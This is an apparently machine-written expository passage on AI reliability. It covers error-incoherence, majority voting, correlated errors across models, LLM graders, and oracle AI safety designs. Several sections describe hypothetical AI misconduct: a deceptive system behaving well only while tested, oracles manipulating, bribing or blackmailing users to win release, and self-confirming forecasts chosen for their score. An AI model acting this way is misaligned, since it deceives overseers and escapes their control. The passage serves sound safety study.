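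In practice, people more often take a vote than an average, and a vote can change the bias for better or worse. If the ten answers in the example reflect the model's true odds, a vote among 1,000 answers to the chemistry question would almost certainly return A, which is right. In history, more votes make the result worse:

| Answers in the vote | Chance that the history vote is right |
|---|---|
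| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. However many answers a system collects, voting can't get more questions right than the model's most common answers would. They find that a vote usually settles within a few dozen answers. Further answers cost money and can only make a wrong result look more certain.

Ten attempts at the history question include the right answer, A, at least once more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994). Picking it out requires an independent way to recognize it. Tests can check code, and a proof checker can confirm a proof, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check.

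### Why longer reasoning might scatter

Hägele and colleagues suggest two causes but say they tested neither. The first starts from the fact that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step (here, each new token) changes the state from which the next step begins. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose steps all lead toward some goal, and very few of the possible dynamical systems are optimizers. The researchers argue that it is therefore hard to train a model to be one, and that this doesn't automatically get easier as models grow.

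The other suggestion is that noise accumulates. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and nothing corrects it, a chain of 20 steps goes wrong about 18% of the time and a chain of 200 steps about 87% of the time. If those errors lead to different answers, the final answers scatter. This only partly fits the result for longer and shorter answers to the same question, because the errors should also have made the longer answers less accurate, and they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

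*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), a LessWrong post, guesses more specifically that most of the scatter arises because information from early in a long text loses its influence on what the model writes later. It proposes testing this by repeating the important information just before the model makes its decision and seeing whether the error disappears, but it doesn't report any results.

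### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper and an accompanying blog post drew criticism within days. The most detailed reply was *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM. The criticism was partly about the word "incoherence", which the paper's first version used without a qualifier. An incoherent person is usually understood to be muddled and ineffective, but by the paper's definition a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 is highly incoherent if its mistakes are random. One commenter recalled a 1976 essay about AI researchers who name something in their programs after a human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait itself.

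A reply from the paper's side accepted this point. It suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe more precisely what they had measured, and said that other meanings of coherence, such as how few mistakes a model makes, also matter for safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, while the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the old term. Sohl-Dickstein stood by the paper but apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily. The revision replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the plainer statement that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors.

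RobertM objects that the measure doesn't depend on how large the error is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but that doesn't show that the model is harmless. A broken program that returns the same answer to everything scores 0 and counts as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken program. He still thinks the model with tiny bias would be better, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one occasion to the next, so its bad behavior would be less likely to add up. That is a reasonable comparison between two systems that fail equally often, but error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a system fails or how much damage one failure does.

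The effect of model size can be read more directly from the charts. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM counters that in most experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. He had first written "almost every experiment" but softened it after a commenter, David Johnston, objected. He points out that for Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest.

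In his defense, Sohl-Dickstein cites a summary chart that shows a clear rise in two of three settings, the survey of opinions and the toy networks. Results are mixed in the third, where real language models answer real questions. The evidence better supports his more cautious conclusion that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent. The revised blog post also calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

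The result on reasoning length is more robust, but its interpretation is uncertain even when answers to the same question are compared. Some questions may have more answers that a person could defend at length. In a physics question, for example, a short calculation might lead to B, while A, C and D each look plausible only after a long argument. Any solver's short attempts would then mostly agree, and the long ones would spread over all four options. The extra scatter would come from the question rather than from any effect of longer reasoning on the model. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers measured the length of each answer but did not control it. When they did control it, with the reasoning budgets, scatter fell slightly in most cases.

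### Does random failure mean there is no goal?

The widest disagreement is over what the measurements imply for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues see them as some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. On their account, the errors of a system with a steady wrong goal would show up as bias.

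Acting at random is sometimes the best way to pursue a goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably, and a commenter on RobertM's post notes that the measure would rate such play as highly incoherent. This problem matters less for factual questions with one right answer, where randomness seldom helps.

A deceptive system is a harder case, because it might behave well whenever it could be under test and wait for a better opportunity to pursue its hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want, so its failures would be mostly bias. RobertM thinks it would look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring. Both can be right, because the bias would appear only once the system acted on its goal. It would have no opportunity to do that on a science quiz, where its honest mistakes could be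 as random as any other system's.

Johnston defends a weaker reading of the results. He argues that if AI systems become very good at achieving goals before they settle on the right ones, their failures should look purposeful and therefore consistent, so finding mostly inconsistent failures is some evidence against that picture. He thinks the direction of the evidence is fairly clear but its strength is unknown, and he would have described it as "extremely weak". RobertM replies that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and that either could fall faster without making a hidden goal less likely.

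The two sides also disagree about how far such measurements can be extrapolated. Sohl-Dickstein argues that trends in small models have often held for much larger ones, and he trusts them more than thought experiments about superintelligence. Total error has largely behaved this way. Its division into bias and variance is less certain to follow such a dependable trend, since Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama3 already differ in this respect.

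Hägele and colleagues identify an important exception. Their tasks had clear targets, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, so they could assume that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. When training rewards the wrong thing, a better model will do the wrong thing more reliably. For example, if human raters consistently prefer long answers and developers train a model on their ratings, the model will pad its answers more reliably as it improves, and that error is almost all bias. The researchers expect this kind of bias to dominate once the rest of the error has shrunk, and they recommend more research on badly chosen training goals.

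### Evidence from later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full measurement on the leading models of late 2026. The closest study is *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which tested two open Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) with written reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests eight times in each mode.

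His measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. In the earlier example, it would be 0.4 for the chemistry question, where the mistakes were three Bs and three Cs, and 1 for the history question. The measure rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On a difficult subset of GPQA, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model. The increase also appeared on the problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. This check was needed because the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the remaining problems might have been ones with a single tempting wrong answer.

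The apparent conflict with the Hot Mess result may arise because Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning in models that were already using it. A model could well become more consistent in its mistakes when it starts to reason, and less consistent when it reasons for unusually long. In support of the second part, Althoubi cites earlier work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied. He also leaves right answers out of his measure, which avoids the problem that error-incoherence rises when mistakes are rare.

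In Althoubi's mathematics test, going from one answer to a vote among eight captured about a quarter of the possible gain, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often, which should make voting less effective, but it also left far fewer problems where a vote could go wrong. He then tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five tests, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

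Other studies find that reasoning makes answers more consistent overall. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gave reworded questions to six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models, and models with long reasoning switched on, were more accurate and more consistent, though many answers still changed with the wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable as agents than comparable models that don't reason. Both results are compatible with the claim about error-incoherence, because total scatter can fall while its share of the remaining error rises.

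Consistent behavior is a poor sign of correctness on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeatedly ran agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and an older Llama model through the same tasks. In 61 cases on hard tasks, an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions, and the automatic grader marked 52 of these cases wrong. According to the paper, about 70% of those 52 were real repeated mistakes. Newer models can therefore still repeat the same mistake, but these cases include only consistent behavior, so they don't show what share of all failures was consistent.

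*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the most recent evidence, tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on groups of four similar prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 95% on a measure that requires success on all four attempts. When a model failed one prompt in a group, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which suggests that it usually had the necessary ability and failed for another reason. However, different models tended to fail on the same prompt, so chance alone does not explain the failures.

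## Different models, the same wrong answers

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this using published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions.

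For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the models matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance would predict.

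Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, with other factors held constant. Sharing a basic network design added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In the same analysis, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm. On Helm, two strong models from different companies would therefore typically share more mistakes than two average models from the same company.

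The pattern also held for judgments without a fixed set of options. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and people rated some of the same pairings. When one model's rating was above the human one, another's usually was too (typical correlation about 0.65). The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a model chosen at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). Some of the 20% may have been rejected because they were unsuitable, however.

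### Correcting for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If both are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they would both be right on 64% of questions by chance. They would both be wrong on 4%, and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so chance agreement is about 65%. If the models agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. For two models that are right only half the time, chance agreement is 33%, so the same 80% agreement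 gives a similarity of 0.70.

The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one that splits it 49 to 51, even though their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

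### When one model grades another

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues gave nine models written answers from 39 models to grade, with no answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%.

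All nine graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because those models were also more accurate, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes can distort grading. They used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. A wrong answer then passes if the grader made the same mistake, and a right answer fails wherever the grader was wrong. Each grader therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones.

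### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and two of the models add nothing.

Most real cases lie in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

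p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If both models have an error rate of 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The last column of the table also assumes that the three models always succeed or fail together on some questions and err independently on the rest.

| Correlation of errors | Two models both wrong | Answer right when two models agree | Majority of three right |
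|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 94% | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 87% | 85.8% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 82% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Choosing models from different families may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts.

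Asking the opposite question can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must both be wrong about one of the claims. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

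### Panels of recent models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

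9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a panel of equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven. The test may exaggerate the problem, since people often disagree about such sentences and a shared verdict that was marked wrong could be a defensible reading.

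Newer models show a similar pattern on another task that calls for judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. The models' majority label scored 0.57 with the experts, so voting didn't bring the models closer to the experts' labels.

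A vote can also be worse than its best member because weaker models outvote a strong one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the majority vote got 84.3%. They attribute this to shared errors and conclude that voting doesn't help. But the 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote beat a typical member by nearly 10 points, though someone who already knew which model was best would have done better using it alone. If models of that average accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between 98% and 84.3% is a better measure of how much shared errors hurt the vote.

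Taking a vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in a test failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, all of them failed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). With many models and only four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every available system is wrong.

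### Why models share mistakes

The most obvious explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. If a mistaken date appears on hundreds of websites, models from several companies may learn it. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Models from the same company share more mistakes than models from different companies, which shared training text could explain, but they may also share designs and methods. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training similar models on separate collections of text and comparing their mistakes.

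Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, could pass mistakes on directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, mention it as a possible cause of shared errors, along with similar training data and designs, but present this as intuition. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude distillation within a company, and still found that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, but this doesn't exclude distillation from a rival's model. Kim and colleagues found that two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public connection between the two. Similarity that close is hard to attribute to shared training data alone, but the answers don't show what caused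 it.

Sometimes the models agree because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven where at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional. On 160 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong, but on most of those they didn't all choose the same answer. The Colombian test also had faults, including an option that read "thirty percent (10%)" and two questions about a resolution the models weren't given.

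Faulty questions make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as its accuracy rises. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3 questions on a 100-question test, and every model gives the true answer to those 3. A model that scores 60% then has 3 of its 40 recorded errors on faulty questions, while one that scores 95% has 3 of its 5 there. Accurate models would appear to share many mistakes even if their real mistakes had nothing in common. This could explain part of the rise in shared errors with accuracy, but hardly the 60% match rate across all the models on Helm.

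Some wrong options may also be attractive in themselves. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of those three, it still preferred that answer when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.

### Scatter around a shared mistake

A model can be inconsistent and still share its mistakes with others. Suppose models from three companies each have a 40% chance of giving the right answer, A, to the history question in the previous section, and a 60% chance of giving B. Each model's answer will often change when the question is repeated, but whenever two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer, B. The majority answer is right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single model. Averaging one model's answers or asking the other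 models can't remove the preference for B, because all three share it.

Chen's measurements suggest that real models share only part of their error. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. By Kohli's formula, three answers from one model count as about 1.2 independent votes, and one answer from each of three models counts as about 1.6. So asking a different model is more informative than asking the same one again. In Chen's test, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best model. This advantage depended on the models being about equally good. Across all possible trios of 15 models of varying quality, a vote on the harder test was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member.

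Without using any test answers, Tieman and Markou tried to find models that make different mistakes. They used a file compressor to compare 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. If two replies compress much better together than separately, they share wording or structure. After correcting for length and for how often each character appears, the researchers chose groups of five models whose replies had the least structure in common. On ten unrelated tests, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

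### Sameness in open-ended answers

Different models may give similar replies even to requests that have no right answer, such as those for a joke or a metaphor. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) called attention to this. Tieman and Markou used prompts from that study and found that the replies of all 38 models were fairly close in meaning. GPT-4o-mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 each built a joke around the same peanut pun.

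Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original study overstated the effect. They did not find the pattern in its best-known example, where models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. The study had also compared replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts. Two people writing metaphors about time will produce more similar sentences than two people writing on different subjects, so much of the measured similarity comes from the shared task. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they leave open whether it amounts to a hivemind. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, although the original study had concluded that the solution would have to come from training.

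## The Oracle AI proposal of 2012 and the dispute over tools and agents

Most of the questions so far had answers that no reply could change, such as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (1932). But people act on answers, so a system that only answers questions can still affect the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers how dangerous such a system, which it calls an Oracle AI, could be if it were more intelligent than people.

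The paper warns that such a system might have flawed goals, which it could pursue directly if it could act freely. An oracle would need a person to carry out its plans, and that person could check the answer or ignore it. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. According to LessWrong's summary, one reason is that an oracle could exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. Physical confinement doesn't help with this, because people have to read the answers for the oracle to be useful.

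The false train time in the Leeds example is a mild case of an answer chosen for its effect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists worse ones, including blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world until someone releases the oracle. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) says that an oracle with the goal of answering correctly might also manipulate people into asking easy questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

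### Karnofsky's case for tools

All these dangers depend on the oracle having a goal. Karnofsky (2012) questioned that assumption in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

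His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action A would maximize some quantity P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. He points out that Watson could have displayed its top candidate answers and their scores instead of playing the quiz.

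Karnofsky distinguished this from an oracle, which he thought people usually imagined as an agent, either a hostile one in a box or one with a carefully designed goal of being helpful. A tool would have no goals. It might misinterpret a question, but nobody would have reason to expect it to deceive them deliberately. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he thought people should expect very capable AI to work the same way.

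*Tools versus agents*, a reply to his post, describes a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering. It produces two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. A person who understands both plans will reject the first, but that understanding depends on how the tool describes them. Armstrong objects, as Gwern Branwen reports in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that the summary might omit the drawback people care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a summary of a complicated plan has to omit nearly everything, and a program with a poor model of human concerns may leave out something important to people.

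### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued before 2012 that every oracle would be driven by goals. In LessWrong's account of his argument, false beliefs far outnumber true ones, and an intelligent system must somehow select the true ones, so it already has the goal of forming correct beliefs. More computing power would help with that goal, so the system might convert everything around it into computers.

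The last step of the argument is the weak one. A chess program selects good moves from a vast number of bad ones, and a faster computer would help it, but it never tries to obtain one because it searches only among chess moves. Karnofsky similarly objected that the argument didn't explain why ordinary software can solve hard problems without becoming an agent.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky later in 2012 was more specific and concentrated on the step in which the tool explains its result to the user. A program that carries out this harmless-sounding step must choose one explanation from a huge number. One natural rule is to choose the explanation that will leave the user with the most accurate beliefs. To follow that rule, the program must predict how the user will react to different words and select words for their effect, much as an agent would.

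In an example he borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient then dies by suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A rule that rewarded good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs would have the opposite fault, because it would reward falsehoods that led to good outcomes.

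Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. The full reason for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would work.

His argument applies to tools that select explanations by their predicted effect on the user. Google Maps doesn't do this when it draws a route. Chatbots are harder to classify. Post-training rewards the wording that human raters prefer, so it selects ways of explaining things for their effect on readers, even if the finished model makes no prediction about the person it is answering.

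### Do tools turn into agents?

Branwen accepts that tools may be possible but argues that agents will replace them, partly for economic reasons. People want to reach their destination more than they want advice about the route. Human approval also limits speed. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. He gives the example of chess teams that pair a person with a computer. At first the person chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including misclicks.

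Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers. A system can learn more if it chooses which data to study, which sources to consult and how long to work on each problem. An agent can also choose to do nothing except answer, so it should eventually do at least as well as a tool. This last argument assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

As of late 2026, the economic argument has held up well in one respect, as companies have built many agents. But agents haven't replaced answering systems, because companies use the same models for both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered the medical questions in the study by Yun and colleagues and also ran some of the agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.

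Such a model becomes an agent largely through the scaffold around it, which supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate calculating from acting. It also makes his proposal less reassuring, because anyone with access to the model can write a scaffold for it. Readers raised this objection in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about his post, and one predicted that tools would not remain "mere tools for long".

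The evidence on whether acting improves answers is mixed. Models with search tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, but in the tests by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with search than without it.

Branwen also uses "agent" more broadly than this report does. He counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action. A chatbot that chooses its own searches is an agent in his sense, but it may have no goal beyond answering the question. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect answering systems to make more choices of their own, but a weaker reason to expect them to pursue goals in the outside world.

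Models can also be very useful without acting. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had GPT-6 Astra predict the results of economics studies from descriptions of them. On 862 forecasts from 21 papers released since May 2026, the median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies). The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers. Vivalt did not test the same model working as an agent, so the study doesn't show which would do better.

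### Answers that make themselves true

Even Google Maps affects what it predicts, because, as Branwen notes, many drivers follow its directions and this changes the traffic. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as prediction that can change reality. Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, is a well-known example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore's view that it had become more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

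Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a bank run, in which frightened customers all try to withdraw their money. If the paper prints 5%, most customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it prints 90%, many rush to the bank and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be honest and perfectly calibrated.

They do not have the same expected error, however. When a forecast p equals the true chance, its average squared error is

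p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.0475 for an answer of 5% and 0.09 for an answer of 90%, so a system that selects the answer with the lowest expected error will print 5%. Its choice largely determines whether there is a bank run, even though nobody has given it a goal about banks.

In this case the choice is welcome. But if the two self-confirming forecasts were 10% and 95%, their errors would be 0.09 and 0.0475, and the same rule would select the bank run, because it favors the more predictable future whether or not it is good for anyone.

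The example is adapted from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their version, a published forecast p changes the chance of a run to

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so the self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The next table applies squared error to this formula.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
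|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error, even though there is a 5.4% chance that no run will happen. This false forecast also makes a run more likely than any of the three honest forecasts does.

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as forecasts can't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that once forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule sometimes gives a false forecast a better score than the only honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the falsehood as small as they like, but these rules are impractical because they reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no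 proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small falsehood.

### When training would reward this

A system can gain from the table only by comparing the effects of its possible forecasts. Ordinary training on old text doesn't reward that, because forecasts can't change events that have already happened. Training on new outcomes need not reward it either. Suppose developers record each week what followed the last forecast and train the system to match it, treating the outcome as fixed. With the bank formula, a first forecast of 50% would drift down to 10%, while one of 70% would drift up to 90%. The system could still contribute to a bank run, but the result would depend on its first forecast rather than on which future gave it a better score.

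*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways the problem could arise unintentionally. A model might search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, which would favor models whose forecasts happened to make the world more predictable. Or a model might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy, and continue to do so after release, when it can influence the outcome. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to prevent this through consequence invariance, a training rule under which the real-world effects of an answer never influence what the system learns.

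### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the maximum reward. They propose two designs that should be safe even in this worst case.

The *counterfactual oracle* gives its answer before a random event determines whether anyone will read it. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred questions, they never see it. An automatic system stores it, waits for the event in question, and scores the oracle's accuracy. In symbols,

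reward = I × S

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. An answer that manipulated its readers would earn nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when it has no readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

The disadvantage is that people who read the answer are no longer in that situation. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. The trained oracle predicts 6, and the company then earns

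0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

In training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5), but the design never rewards the oracle for finding it.

Learning is also slow. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only 1% of its questions. The automatic system must be able to score the hidden answers, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment in those cases. And when an answer stays hidden, the operators can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

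### An oracle with a short list of answers

The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", which are unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. The operators reward each answer separately, so the oracle gains nothing by spreading a plan over several replies.

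Most questions need longer answers than a strict limit on message length allows. Suppose the designers are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. That allows 32 different answers, but a question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second, each could provide half of a dangerous message.

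A short list also doesn't prevent self-confirming answers, because people read every answer. In the bank example, a list with only "5%" and "90%" would be enough to start a run. To avoid this problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when the answer is given. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

The short list's one advantage over the counterfactual design is that the operators can use the answer before they score it. For example, they could ask the oracle which of several research projects to fund, and fund the one it chose. To score the answer, they would also have to fund a second project, picked at random. The reward would depend on how much better the oracle's choice turned out, which people could judge however they liked.

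### Later results

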